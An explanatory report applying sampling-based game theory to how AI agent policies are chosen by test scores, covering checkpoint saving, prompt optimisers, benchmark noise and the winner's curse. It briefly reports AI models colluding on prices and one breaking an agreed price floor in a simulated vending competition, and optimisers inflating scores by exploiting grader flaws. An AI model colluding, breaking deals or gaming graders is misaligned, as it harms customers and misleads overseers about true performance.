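Researchers already run AI agents in episodes of this kind. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) uses a public goods game with three agents, the smallest group in which two players could form something like a coalition against the third. Even with one episode per candidate, the model's prediction for such a test depends on how many opponents each episode contains and whether the developer draws them separately.

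*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes the Concordia Contest, which placed agents in simulated social situations ranging from haggling to collective action by workers. In its "visitor" scenarios, the agent under test joined a majority who all followed the same background strategy. The designers chose situations that reward finding mutual gains, so the scores do not follow the prisoner's dilemma, but a developer could use the same mix of agents in a harder game.

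In the three-player dilemma, giving both opponents in an episode the same strategy would bring back the two-player result, because the developer in effect makes only one draw per episode. The cooperating candidate scores 4 with chance p and 0 otherwise, and the defecting candidate scores 5 with chance p and 1 otherwise. The cooperator again wins with chance p(1 − p), and cooperation dies out. Drawing opponents separately in only half of the episodes would sustain about 26% cooperators.

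A developer who wanted to check Sethi's condition would also need to test the right groups. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026) has agents play a four-player game in which they either harvest apples or do the unrewarded cleaning that keeps the apples coming. Its groups include four agents of one type, three of one type with one of another, and an even split between two types. Sethi's condition concerns a cooperator that meets exactly one other cooperator, so the developer would compare a cooperator's score in an evenly split group with a defector's score in a group of four defectors. A group of one cooperator and three defectors wouldn't test the condition, because the cooperator meets no other cooperators.

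Larger groups can also make cooperation more fragile. One example is the game used in *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026), in which six players start with 40 units each and contribute to a pool over ten rounds. If the pool falls short of 120 units, a catastrophe may destroy everything they have kept. Each player's equal share of the target is 20 units.

Suppose that the risk of catastrophe is 90%, that developers score each candidate by its expected payoff, and that the market contains only two policies, one that contributes 20 units in total and one that contributes nothing. A contributing candidate keeps 20 units if all five opponents contribute. If any opponent contributes nothing, the pool falls short and the candidate's expected payoff is 2. A candidate that contributes nothing always leaves the pool short, so its expected payoff is 4.

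The contributing candidate therefore wins only if all five of its opponents contribute, which gives w(p) = p⁵. This is below p for every mix of the two policies, so one trial each drives contributors out even if they start as a large majority. When 90% of the market contributes, a developer picks the contributor in only 59% of tests, so the share of contributors falls. A long test would favour contributing in that market, because contributors average about 12.6 units and the others average 4.

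Huynh and colleagues study selection on average payoffs, using results from five commercial AI models. In their simulations, agents tended to copy others that earned more. When the population was a single group of six, selection favoured the model that contributed least, because all members faced the same pool and whoever gave less kept more. When 30 agents met in randomly drawn groups, selection at moderate and high risk favoured a model that contributed exactly its equal share.

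## Why can two or three trials of each policy sustain cooperation?

With one trial of each policy, cooperators in a market of defectors win slightly too few tests to keep their share. A second trial gives the cooperating candidate another chance to meet a cooperator. When cooperators are rare, this roughly doubles its chance of winning, as long as the gain from meeting one cooperator outweighs the loss from meeting one defector.

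### How much one good meeting must outweigh

Suppose a cooperating candidate with k episodes meets one cooperator and k − 1 defectors. It gains 1 from the cooperator and loses l to each defector, so its total is 1 − (k − 1)l. A defecting candidate that meets only defectors totals 0. The cooperating candidate therefore wins if

l < 1/(k − 1).

The cooperating opponent could appear in any of the k episodes, so when p is small, one appears in about kp of all tests. When k is at least 2, kp exceeds p and the cooperators' share grows. Arigapudi and colleagues prove that universal defection is unstable when l is below 1/(k − 1) and stable when l is above it. Above that threshold, the cooperating candidate needs at least two cooperating opponents, and the chance of meeting two shrinks with the square of p.

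The limit on l is 1 with two episodes, 1/2 with three, 1/3 with four and 1/10 with eleven. The gain g from defecting on a cooperator has no limit here. It matters only if the defecting candidate meets a cooperator, and when defection is nearly universal, the two candidates almost never both meet one in the same test.

If l equals exactly 1/(k − 1), a cooperating candidate that meets a single cooperating opponent ties at 0 with the defecting candidate. If a coin flip decides ties, the cooperating candidate wins about kp/2 of the tests, which is enough for the cooperators' share to grow when k is 3 or more. The share shrinks if ties go to the defector.

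The same reasoning extends to games with more than two actions. As Izquierdo and Izquierdo restate the condition, an equilibrium is stable if the alternative actions can be ordered so that meeting one opponent who uses an action never makes that action, or any later one, win the test. The prisoner's dilemma has only one alternative to defection, so defection is stable if meeting one cooperating opponent never makes cooperation win.

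### How much cooperation survives

Instability means that cooperators spread from a small start, but not how far. The clearest case has both g and l below 1/(k − 1). Suppose the cooperating candidate meets i cooperators and the defecting candidate meets j. The cooperating candidate's lead is

(i − j) − [(k − i)l + jg].

If i is larger than j, the bracket is a sum of at most k − 1 terms, each below 1/(k − 1), so it is less than 1. The difference i − j is at least 1 and so exceeds the bracket, which means the cooperating candidate wins. If i is at most j, the defecting candidate wins. The test therefore picks the cooperating candidate exactly when that candidate has met more cooperators than the defecting candidate has.

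Each candidate is equally likely to meet the larger number. Writing m(p) for the chance that they meet the same number,

w(p) = (1 − m(p))/2.

Arigapudi and colleagues prove that a market with these payoffs reaches a single stable mix from any start that includes both policies, with cooperators making up between 28% and 50% of it. This happens because the curve w(p) starts at zero with slope k, bends downwards throughout and never reaches one half, so it crosses the line w(p) = p only once above zero. The cooperators' share rises when it is below that crossing and falls when it is above, so it settles there.

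More episodes make it less likely that both candidates meet the same number of cooperators, so w(p) rises with k and the crossing moves to the right.

| Episodes per candidate | g and l must both be below | Stable share of cooperators |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 28% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 33% |
| 4 | 0.33 | 36% |
| 10 | 0.11 | 41% |
| 100 | 0.01 | 47% |

The three-player dilemma with one trial also gives 28%. A candidate there meets two opponents in one episode, while here it meets them over two episodes. In both cases, the candidate that meets more cooperators wins, and the defector wins if both meet the same number.

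### The textbook payoffs

The payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 correspond to g = 1 and l = 0.5. With two episodes, l is below the limit of 1, so universal defection is unstable, but g is exactly at the limit. The grid shows every combination of totals, with the chance of each result that can lead to the cooperator being selected.

| | Defector meets no cooperators: 2 points | Defector meets one: 6 points | Defector meets two: 10 points |
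|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator meets no cooperators: 0 points | Defector wins | Defector wins | Defector wins |
| Cooperator meets one: 3 points | **Cooperator wins**, 2p(1 − p)³ | Defector wins | Defector wins |
| Cooperator meets two: 6 points | **Cooperator wins**, p²(1 − p)² | **Tie**, 2p³(1 − p) | Defector wins |

If a coin decides the tie, then

w(p) = 2p(1 − p)³ + p²(1 − p)² + p³(1 − p).

Setting this equal to p and dividing by p gives 2p³ − 5p² + 5p − 1 = 0. The only real solution is about 0.26, so any market that starts with some of each policy ends up with about 26% cooperators. If ties went to the cooperator, their share would be 28%, and if ties went to the defector, it would be just under 25%.

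This growth is much faster than the decline under single trials. Cooperators go from 1% of the market to 20% in about five rounds of replacement, or roughly two years if developers replace a fifth of their agents each month. With one trial of each policy, their fall from 5% to 1% takes 80 rounds.

With three episodes, l is exactly at the limit. A cooperating candidate totals 0, 3, 6 or 9 points, depending on how many cooperators it meets, and a defecting candidate totals 3, 7, 11 or 15. A cooperator that meets one cooperator therefore ties with a defector that meets none. When cooperators are rare, this tie is the most common way for a cooperating candidate to avoid losing. The stable share of cooperators is about 13% if a coin flip decides ties, 25% if ties go to the cooperator, and zero if they go to the defector. A developer might break such a tie without much thought, for instance by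 keeping the first candidate in the list.

With four episodes, a cooperating candidate that meets one cooperator scores 3 points, while a defecting candidate that meets only defectors scores 4. The cooperating candidate therefore needs to meet two cooperators to win, and this doesn't happen often enough to sustain cooperation, whatever the share of cooperators in the market. If a market with 26% cooperators switched from two episodes to four, their share would fall below 1% in four to five rounds.

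The table compares the four tests, with a coin deciding ties.

| Episodes per candidate | Chance of selecting the cooperator when 10% of the market cooperates | Stable share of cooperators | Average points per episode at the stable share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.0% | 0% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 15.5% | 26% | 1.71 |
| 3 | 10.9% | 13% | 1.36 |
| 4 | 3.5% | 0% | 1.00 |

Arigapudi and colleagues' general stability condition excludes games with ties like these between the relevant totals. Izquierdo and Izquierdo object that such ties can occur even in two-player games whose individual payoffs have no special relationship. Adding up payoffs over several episodes can produce ties that a single episode would not.

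### Other payoffs with two or three episodes

Arigapudi and colleagues also analyse every prisoner's dilemma for k = 2 and k = 3, apart from ties. If l is above 1/(k − 1), every market ends in universal defection, whatever g is. If l is below that threshold, every market that starts with both policies in a given game ends at the same mix, with 24% to 33% cooperators. The exact share depends on which combinations of meetings let the cooperator win.

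| Episodes per candidate | Loss l | Gain g | Stable share of cooperators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Below 1 | Below 1 | 28.2% |
| 2 | Below 1 | Above 1 | 24.5% |
| 3 | Below 0.5 | Below 0.5 | 33.2% |
| 3 | Below 0.5 | Above 0.5, with g + l below 1 | 32.3% |
| 3 | Below 0.5 | Below 2, with g + l above 1 | 25.0% |
| 3 | Below 0.5 | Above 2 | 24.5% |

With two episodes, raising g by increasing the lone defector's payoff from 5 points to 500 would only reduce the cooperators' share from 26% to 24.5%. However large g is, a cooperating candidate still wins when it meets at least one cooperator and the defecting candidate meets none. But if l rises from just below 1 to just above it, cooperation disappears.

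For the furniture company, the size of a bluffer's best deals therefore matters less than how badly an open agent does against a bluffer. A rule that limited the open agent's losses, such as a right to cancel a sale, could keep open agents in the market even if successful bluffing remained very profitable.

### What is unproved for four or more episodes

For larger k, Arigapudi and colleagues' proof covers only games where both g and l are below 1/(k − 1), and they leave the rest to future research. If only g exceeds this limit, cooperators persist because they can invade a market of defectors, but no general proof shows that they always settle at the same share. If l exceeds the limit, a market of defectors recovers from small disturbances, but a market that starts with many cooperators might not end in universal defection.

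A direct calculation rules out that last possibility for four episodes, but not for five. With g = 0.2 and l = 0.26, slightly above its limit of 0.25, a cooperating candidate that meets one cooperator in five episodes totals 1 − 4 × 0.26 = −0.04, so it narrowly loses to a defecting candidate that meets none. In every other case, the candidate that meets more cooperators wins, as before.

When cooperators are rare, that one case accounts for most of the wins they would otherwise have had. In a market with 10% cooperators, the test picks the cooperator only 7.5% of the time, so their share shrinks. When cooperators are more common, the cooperating candidate more often meets two or more of them, so losing that one case removes a smaller part of its wins. With 20% cooperators, the test picks the cooperator 20.6% of the time, so their share grows.

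Markets that start with less than about 18% cooperators end in universal defection, while those that start above that share settle at about 31% cooperators. With these payoffs, predicting where a market will end up requires knowing its history as well as a developer's testing procedure.

### Why many trials restore defection

For any fixed payoffs, selection favours defection again if each candidate is tested over enough episodes. The defecting candidate's expected lead per episode is gp + l(1 − p), which is at least the smaller of g and l. Over k episodes, the expected lead in total score grows in proportion to k, while the typical effect of luck grows only with the square root of k. With the textbook payoffs and ten episodes per candidate, the cooperator wins under 3% of tests when half the market cooperates, and about 0.5% when a tenth does.

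Osborne and Rubinstein prove that if a sequence of sampling equilibria converges as the number of trials grows, its limit is a Nash equilibrium. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma, so the share of cooperators must approach zero. This result alone would still allow a small share of cooperators at every finite number of trials. Sandholm and colleagues rule this out by proving that a dominant action, here defection, is globally stable once the number of trials is large enough.

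Sandholm and colleagues' result is harder to prove than it looks because, although a long test rarely picks the wrong candidate, rare mistakes are enough to maintain a small share of cooperators. If cooperators make up one in a million, one mistaken selection in a million would maintain their share. The proof therefore has to show that mistakes become rare faster than cooperators do. It shows this near universal defection using large deviations theory, which measures how unlikely very unrepresentative samples are.

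The number of episodes needed to make universal defection stable depends on the payoffs. It becomes stable once k exceeds 1 + 1/l. This threshold is 3 for the textbook payoffs, 11 if l = 0.1 and 101 if l = 0.01. In the book exchange, where people decide whether to give away books that others value more, the threshold is three trials by Sandholm and colleagues' formula. Everyone keeping both books is unstable with one or two trials of each action and stable with four or more.

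These results are consistent with the table in which 100 episodes sustain 47% cooperators, because the payoffs in that table change with k so that the total payoff lost by cooperating stays small compared with the payoff from one lucky meeting. If we fix the payoffs and increase k, defection returns. *Heterogeneous Noise and Stable Miscoordination* (2023) makes a similar point about coordination games, in which players gain by matching their actions but may disagree about which match is best. Players in that model sample each other's actions, not payoffs. For any minimum sample size, some payoffs allow a stable mix in which more than half of meetings end in a mismatch.

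More trials do not always move a market steadily towards its Nash equilibrium, either. Sandholm and colleagues give a game with these payoffs:

| | Opponent uses action 1 | Opponent uses action 2 | Opponent uses action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player uses action 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Player uses action 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Player uses action 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Action 1 is dominant, and everyone does best when everyone uses it. That outcome is stable with one trial of each action, unstable with two, and stable with three or more. With two trials, action 1 totals 7 if it meets one user of action 2, while action 2 totals 8 against two users of action 1. With three trials, action 1 totals 13 if it meets one user of action 2, and action 2 totals 12 against three users of action 1, so a single meeting with a user of action 2 no longer makes action 1 score lower. Stability depends on the number of trials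 in the same way as in the textbook prisoner's dilemma, but here using two trials makes the outcome worse.

In games without a dominant action, the population may not settle when each strategy is tested many times. In the centipede game, two players take turns to stop or continue. Both gain if the game continues for a while, but in the only Nash equilibrium the first player stops at once. Sandholm, Izquierdo and Izquierdo (2019), in *Best experienced payoff dynamics and cooperation in the centipede game*, find that testing each strategy once leads to play that lasts almost to the end, while testing strategies many times leads to cycles. Osborne and Rubinstein's theorem concerns the rest points of the process, which a cycling population never reaches.

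### When more testing leaves everyone worse off

With the textbook payoffs, the average score falls from 1.71 points when every developer uses two episodes to 1 point when every developer uses four. More accurate selection removes the cooperators, so agents of both kinds lose what they gained from meeting them.

Osborne and Rubinstein illustrate the same effect with a simpler game. A player gets nothing if the opponent takes the top action. If the opponent takes the bottom action, the player gets 2 from the top action and 1 from the bottom one. With one trial of each action, about 59% of players choose the top action, and the average payoff is about 0.66. As the number of trials grows, everyone moves to the top action and the average payoff falls to zero.

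In that game, the extra research leaves every player worse off. In the furniture market, a company's payoff depends on which agent it selects. With 26% cooperators, a defecting agent averages 2.04 points and a cooperating one 0.78, which is less than the 1 point every agent gets under universal defection. But before it tests, a company can expect 1.71 points, so every company would prefer a market in which everyone tests twice to one in which everyone tests four times.

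The companies would have trouble keeping to such an arrangement. A single company that tested thoroughly would always select the bluffing agent and average 2.04 points, 0.33 more than its expected score with two episodes. Each company therefore has a reason to test more, apart from the cost of the tests, although all of them lose if everyone does.

### Developers who use different numbers of episodes

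Real developers would not all choose the same k. Sandholm and colleagues note that their main results carry over when the number of trials varies at random, because the chance of selecting each action is then a weighted average of its chances under the different tests. Near universal defection, a developer who uses k episodes selects the cooperator with chance of about kp if l is below 1/(k − 1), and almost never if l is above it. Universal defection is therefore unstable if

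the sum of k × (share of developers who use k episodes) is greater than 1,

counting only values of k for which one cooperating opponent is enough to win. With the textbook payoffs, one and two episodes count in full. Three episodes count at half weight if a coin decides ties, and larger numbers do not count.

Suppose 60% of developers use two episodes and 40% test so thoroughly that they always choose the defector. The sum is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, so cooperators survive, although they make up only about 7% of the market. Once half the developers test thoroughly, the sum falls to 1 and cooperation dies out. Cooperation also dies out if half the developers use one episode and half test thoroughly, because the sum is then only 0.5.

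Arigapudi and colleagues derived a condition of this kind for hawk–dove games in which buyers and sellers either insist on a better price or give way. Because buyers meet only sellers, the condition multiplies one sum for each side of the market and compares the product with 1. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same method shows that if all the developers on one side test thoroughly, that side's sum is zero and cooperation disappears on both sides, however few episodes the other side's developers use. If 30% of the sellers' developers use two episodes and the rest test thoroughly, the sellers' sum is 0.6. If every buyer's developer uses two episodes, the buyers' sum is 2 and the product is 2 × 0.6 = 1.2, which is above 1, so a few cooperators can spread on both sides.

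More recent work has studied hawk–dove games. *Heterogeneous Noise and Stable Miscoordination* reports that, under payoff sampling, differences in sample size make a stable mix of insisting and giving way easier to sustain but are not necessary for it. Arigapudi and Heller (2025), in *Stable Mixing in Hawk–Dove Games under Best Experienced Payoff Dynamics*, list research on sampling dynamics, and the 2021 paper is still their only entry for the prisoner's dilemma.

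## How are AI policies chosen by test scores in practice?

Real selection procedures share some features of the sampling model, but they seldom draw opponents from a market of policies already in use.

### Saving the best checkpoint

A policy that learns from rewards does not improve steadily, so a version from the middle of training may be better than the final one. Developers therefore save copies during training, called checkpoints, and keep the one with the best test score.

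Stable-Baselines3, a software library for reinforcement learning, automates selection by test score with its EvalCallback tool. By default, the tool runs the current policy for five episodes in a separate test environment after every 10,000 training steps. It saves the policy if its average reward is higher than every earlier average. At this default rate, a training run of a million steps compares 100 candidates.

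The episodes are usually fresh, because the test environment starts each one in new random conditions unless the developer fixes them. The tool compares each new average with the highest one on record without retesting the checkpoint that earned it, so a checkpoint that happened to get five easy episodes remains the winner until another beats its score. Training continues from the latest version even if an earlier checkpoint scored higher, and the developer retrieves the saved winner at the end.

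Some tasks, such as balancing a pole, give the policy no opponents. If a developer built an environment that supplied a random bargaining partner in each episode, the test would resemble the sampling model with k = 5 and many candidates. With two candidates and the textbook payoffs, five episodes each are enough to eliminate cooperators.

### Testing new versions against old ones

DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero, which learned by playing against itself, tested each new version of its neural network in 400 games against the best version so far. The new version replaced the best one only if it won more than 55% of the games. A version that passed then played the games that later versions learned from, and became the opponent for the next candidate.

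The threshold made it hard to pass by luck, since a new version exactly as strong as the old one would win more than 220 of 400 games only about 2% of the time. AlphaGo Zero's successor, AlphaZero, dropped the test and updated a single network continually.

In Go, one player's win is the other's loss, so the players have nothing to gain by cooperating. The same kind of match would be a poor way to choose a bargaining agent for a market, because an open agent would score 0 points to a bluffer's 5 every time.

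### One episode each for a thousand networks

Neuroevolution improves neural networks by making random changes to them and keeping the best results. *Deep Neuroevolution* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2017) used it to train networks to play Atari games. Each of the 1,000 networks in a generation played one full episode. The 20 highest scorers became parents, and every new network was a copy of a randomly chosen parent with small random changes.

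Each new generation included one unchanged copy of the best network, called the elite. A single episode is weak evidence for picking the best of 1,000 networks, so the top 10 each played another 30 episodes, and the one with the highest average score became the elite. Each episode was fresh because it began with a random number of idle moves, up to 30. The networks' only opponents were the ones built into the games.

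Such and colleagues varied the number of test episodes by task. To teach a simulated humanoid to walk, they ran 12,500 networks for five episodes each and kept 625 as parents. They did not retest the leaders on this task, because they ran those experiments before they improved their method. In a maze where the same network always produced the same result, they needed only one episode per network.

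### Optimisers that rewrite prompts and programs

Developers who build agents on a large language model often leave the model as it is and change its instructions or the code around it. Several optimisers now automate this work. A language model writes a new version of the instructions or code, and the optimiser tests it and decides whether to keep it.

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, present an optimiser of that name that works on prompts:

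1. It picks an existing prompt, the parent, and runs it on three training tasks.
2. A language model reads what happened and rewrites the prompt to produce a child.
3. The child attempts the same three tasks. If its average is higher than the parent's, it joins the pool of candidates and attempts every task in a larger validation set.
4. When the budget runs out, the optimiser returns the prompt with the best validation average.

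The validation sets ranged from 45 competition mathematics problems to 300 questions. *AdaGEPA* (2026) states that the child has to score strictly higher than its parent to pass the first test.

Parent and child attempt the same tasks, but a language model can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. If the parent solves any given task half the time and the child 60% of the time, then on a three-task test the child scores higher 44% of the time, ties 31% and scores lower 25%. If those rates were swapped, the child would be worse than the parent but would still pass 25% of the time. The optimiser has a second chance to catch such mistakes on the larger validation set.

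Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *The Resolution Hypothesis*, ran seven optimisers of this kind, including GEPA. The table shows how the other six chose what to keep on three of the four benchmarks.

| Optimiser | What it rewrites | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| SkillOpt-Lite | A document of advice for the agent | An edit that scores at least 2 points above the current version |
| HarnessLens | Instructions, advice and tool descriptions | The best validation score among edits that beat the current version on 5 or 6 training tasks |
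| Meta-Harness | The code around the model | The best training score among 5 candidates |
| AHE | The code around the model | The best validation score among 5 versions |
| Trace2Skill | A document of advice for the agent | Every proposed change, without a test |
| ReasoningBank | A store of memories | Every memory, without a test |

These procedures computed every validation score from one run per task. The validation sets had 39 to 70 tasks on three of the benchmarks and 18 on the fourth, Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on command-line work.

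An optimiser can also search for a complete program. In *EliteTable* (Farmer, 2026), a language model wrote programs to control simulated machines, such as a lunar lander or a racing car. Each search ran for ten generations of up to 50 candidates. Every candidate ran from the same ten starting conditions, and the ten programs with the highest averages stayed in a table that the model drew on for the next generation. When scores tied, edits of earlier programs ranked above programs already in the table, which ranked above entirely new ones.

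These optimisers use shared episodes, and their tasks contain no other policy whose behaviour depends on what earlier developers selected. For example, selecting a better prompt for answering questions doesn't make the questions harder for the next prompt.

### Ranking models that compete in one market

Vending-Bench, a test by the company Andon Labs, is closer to the furniture market. A language model runs a simulated vending machine business for a year, finding suppliers, negotiating with them and setting prices. In Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* listing, each model's score is its average over five such runs. Some suppliers are adversarial, but they are part of the simulation.

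In a second version, the Arena, each model has its own machine and competes with the others. The conference organiser AI Engineer (2026) reports from a talk by Andon Labs' Lukas Petersson that the models can undercut each other's prices or make deals. One run takes about 2,000 turns, compared with 175 or fewer in the other benchmarks on a slide that AI Engineer reproduces. Runs this long make it expensive to give each model many episodes.

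Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a simulated test in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran competing vending machines on a busy San Francisco street. The models could email each other under pseudonyms and began to coordinate prices. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a price floor and then undercut it shortly afterwards. On average, Claude Opus 5 ended up with the most money, $11,182.

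For the sellers, keeping to the agreed price is cooperation and undercutting it is defection, although undercutting benefits customers. The candidates in this test are also each other's opponents. If one candidate cooperates and two defect, the cooperator faces two defectors, while each defector faces one defector and one cooperator. Opponents are therefore neither drawn fresh for each candidate nor fully shared between candidates.

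The Arena produces a ranking but doesn't replace any policy by itself. A company might use the ranking to decide which model to deploy, which would make the winner more common in real markets. The link between ranking and replacement is much less direct than in the sampling model, where every test ends with a replacement.

### How much identical runs differ

Scores vary between identical runs even when there is no opponent. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* reports that scores differed between runs even when the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses words, was set to zero. Tiny differences in computation can change an early word, and the agent may then take a different approach to the whole task.

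Results vary more on single tasks than in overall scores. One coding agent in that study solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt. Over five attempts, it solved 52.9% at least once but only 15.5% every time. *AgentLens* (2026) reports a similar pattern in five runs of one coding agent. The overall score had a standard deviation of 0.94 on a 100-point scale, but 16 of the 32 test cases passed in some runs and failed in others. A developer who uses two or three tasks sees mostly this single-task variation, because there are too few tasks for it to average out.

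How many runs a developer needs depends on the size of the difference between candidates. Let s be the standard deviation of a single run's score and d the true difference between two candidates. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none, each candidate needs about

N = 2 × (2.8 × s / d)²

runs. With s = 1.5 percentage points, which is typical of the coding agents in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, it takes 9 runs each to detect a difference of 2 points and 36 to detect a difference of 1 point. Halving the difference quadruples the number of runs.

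The weaker of two agents can easily win a comparison based on three runs each. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) tests coding agents paired with language models. When two agents used the same model, the weaker one came out ahead in 28% to 44% of the possible draws of three runs each. Detecting even the widest gap between two agents on the same model would have taken about 66 runs of each.

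Statistical tests can mislead when researchers take a single run as typical of a system. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a 2018 experiment by Reimers and Gurevych, who compared one score from each of two identical systems. They found apparently significant differences in up to 26% of comparisons.

Zeng and colleagues measured the problem on a larger scale, with 1,030 separate runs of the seven optimisers. They distinguished two kinds of luck that affect comparisons between optimisers. An optimiser may produce a better or worse prompt each time it runs, and the same prompt may score differently each time someone tests it. In published papers, a new method typically led its strongest rival by 3.4 points. The table shows how many runs of each method are needed to detect a lead of that size, and how often one run per method identified the best of four methods that rewrite text.

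| Benchmark | Type of task | Runs needed per method | Best of four identified by one run each |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpreadsheetBench | Editing spreadsheets | 5 | 67% |
| OfficeQA | Answering questions from documents | 10 | 51% |
| ALFWorld | Household tasks in a text simulation | 19 | 73% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line work | 23 | 33% |

A random guess would be right 25% of the time. One run did relatively well on ALFWorld despite the noisy scores because the methods there often differed by much more than 3.4 points.

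Optimisers have the same difficulty when they choose between candidates. Zeng and colleagues collected 100 documents of advice for an agent and ran the agent with each document many times on 11 Terminal-Bench tasks. They gave various selection rules only one or two runs and used the remaining runs to measure how good each document was. Choosing the document with the higher score in one run identified the better of two documents 49.7% of the time, about the same as chance. Language models that read the full record of the run did no better.

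Rankings can be much more stable when the candidates' scores are far apart. In *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests how well agents speed up software, eight agents attempted every task three times. Their overall scores had standard deviations of 0.6 to 3.9 points, but the same agents came first, second and last in every round. The leader averaged 35.8% and the runner-up 29.7%. Only the third and fourth agents swapped places, along with the fifth to seventh, whose averages were within 3 points of each other.

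A few runs are therefore enough to find a large advantage, but it may not be one the developer wants. Zeng and colleagues examined gains of 10 to 40 points made by optimisers and found that many came from flaws in the grading. On one benchmark, for example, the grader treated every spreadsheet formula as an empty cell, so agents could score higher by writing plain values. Adding one sentence to the original prompt reproduced a median of 90% of the reported gain. After the flawed graders were repaired, the median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8.

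Defection resembles these shortcuts in that it raises the score against every opponent, so a test has many chances to detect this advantage. Fresh episodes can still hide it.

### The winner's curse

A candidate that wins a test has usually had some luck, so its score tends to overstate how well it will do later, an effect called the winner's curse.

Suppose the furniture company tests five identical copies of its open agent in a market where half of the policies cooperate. Each copy gets one fresh episode and scores 3 points if it meets a cooperator and 0 if it meets a defector. The agent's true average is 1.5 points. But at least one of the five copies scores 3 in 31 out of 32 such tests on average, so the mean winning score is 2.9. With two episodes per copy, it is still 2.6 points per episode. The company loses nothing by picking the winner, since the copies are identical, but it will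 overestimate the agent if it expects the winning score to last.

When the candidates differ, the winner's curse is worse for those that need more luck to win. In the market where two-episode tests keep the share of cooperators at 26%, cooperators have a true average of 0.78 points, but selected cooperators averaged 1.79 in their tests. Selected defectors averaged 2.38, against a true average of 2.04. Cooperators survive in this market because developers treat their lucky scores as true averages.

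Repeated selection adds to the overstatement. Zeng and colleagues followed eight runs each of SkillOpt-Lite and GEPA on Terminal-Bench, where each new version of the prompts and advice had to beat an earlier version's recorded score. The scores recorded during optimisation rose by 6.9 to 9.0 points. When Zeng and colleagues tested every version eight more times on the same tasks, the change ranged from a loss of 3.2 points to a gain of 0.4, so the recorded improvements were mostly due to luck.

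Large improvements can survive a new test. Farmer ran the best program from each generation of his searches on 100 starting conditions that the search had not used. In four of his six control tasks, including the lunar lander and the racing car, the final winner beat the first generation's winner in all ten searches. In a fifth, the first winners already had the maximum score. In the sixth, swinging up a jointed arm, scores rose during the search but fell on the new conditions in six of the ten searches. Six out of ten could easily be chance, so the search may not have made the programs worse, but there is no sign that it improved them.

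The winner's curse remains even when all programs are tested on the same episodes. A program can win because it happens to suit the ten starting conditions in the test, and retesting it on those conditions will repeat the error. The usual remedy is to retest on new episodes. Such and colleagues ran their ten leading networks on 30 more episodes before choosing an elite, and they reported final results from another 200. A furniture company that retested each winner this way would find that many of the cooperators it selected had been lucky.

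### How closely the procedures match the model

All of these procedures favour high scores, although neuroevolution keeps 20 parents and EliteTable keeps ten programs, while the sampling model keeps one winner. They differ more in the opponents that candidates face. Two of them normally use fresh episodes, but neither draws opponents from a population of policies. AlphaGo Zero and the Arena test policies against each other, but the opponents are the other candidates.

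The model fits a live trial better than it fits the automated procedures in the table. If a company let each version of its agent handle the next few deals, each version would meet its own sample of the agents in the market, and the winner would join them.

| Procedure | Two candidates at a time | Few episodes each | Fresh episodes | Opponents drawn from policies in use | Winner becomes a later opponent |
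|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint saving in Stable-Baselines3 | No, often dozens | Yes, 5 by default | Yes, unless the developer fixes the conditions | Only if the developer builds them in | No |
| AlphaGo Zero's test of new versions | Yes | No, 400 games | No, the candidates play each other | No, only the best earlier version | Yes |
| Neuroevolution on Atari games | No, 1,000 | Yes, 1, then 30 more for the top 10 | Yes | No | No |
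| GEPA | Yes in the first test, no in the final choice | Yes in the first test (3 tasks), no in the final choice | No, shared | No | No |
| EliteTable | No, up to 50 per generation | Partly, 10 | No, shared | No | No |
| Vending-Bench Arena | No, 3 in the August 2026 test | Unclear for the Arena; 5 in the single-agent version | No, the candidates share a market | No, the other candidates | Only if companies act on the ranking |

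## Do shared episodes, more candidates or noisy scores change the result?

Many real tests give every candidate the same episodes, compare more than two candidates, or produce scores that vary from run to run. Each feature changes what happens to cooperators in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma. The dilemma results below are calculated directly from the payoffs, not taken from published findings, so each comes with its steps.

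### Shared episodes

Suppose the furniture company sends both versions of its agent to the same k opponents, and i of those opponents cooperate. The totals are:

- cooperating candidate: i − (k − i)l
- defecting candidate: i(1 + g)

The defecting candidate's lead grows by g in every episode with a cooperator and by l in every episode with a defector, so after k episodes, i of them with cooperators, it leads by ig + (k − i)l. Since g and l are both positive, it wins every test for any k. The test therefore never selects a cooperator, and the cooperators' share falls at the rate p, as under action sampling.

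Action sampling requires the developer to know the payoffs, but shared episodes do not. The company runs its other version against the same buyer and sees what it earns. Osborne and Rubinstein contrast their own procedure with one that compares all the actions against a single representative opponent. They argue that this second procedure requires a player to understand how the outcome depends on both players' actions. A developer who can restart a simulated opponent can make the comparison without that understanding.

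*An Introduction to ABED* (Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Sandholm, 2018) describes free software for simulating games in large populations. One option makes an agent test all its candidate strategies against the same sample of opponents, instead of drawing a separate sample for each strategy. With the textbook payoffs and two episodes per candidate, turning this option on would reduce the stable share of cooperators from 26% to zero.

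In every prisoner's dilemma, a cooperator can win some tests with fresh episodes, even though defection is dominant. Dominance means that defection earns more against the same opponent, but in fresh episodes the two candidates may meet different opponents. Defection would win every test only if it *overwhelmed* cooperation, which Sandholm and colleagues define as having a worst payoff higher than the other action's best. Defection can't overwhelm cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma because two cooperators each earn more than two defectors.

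Sharing only some of the episodes can also be enough to remove cooperators. Suppose each candidate gets two episodes with the textbook payoffs. Both candidates meet the same first opponent, and each then meets a second opponent of its own. The cooperating candidate avoids losing in only two cases:

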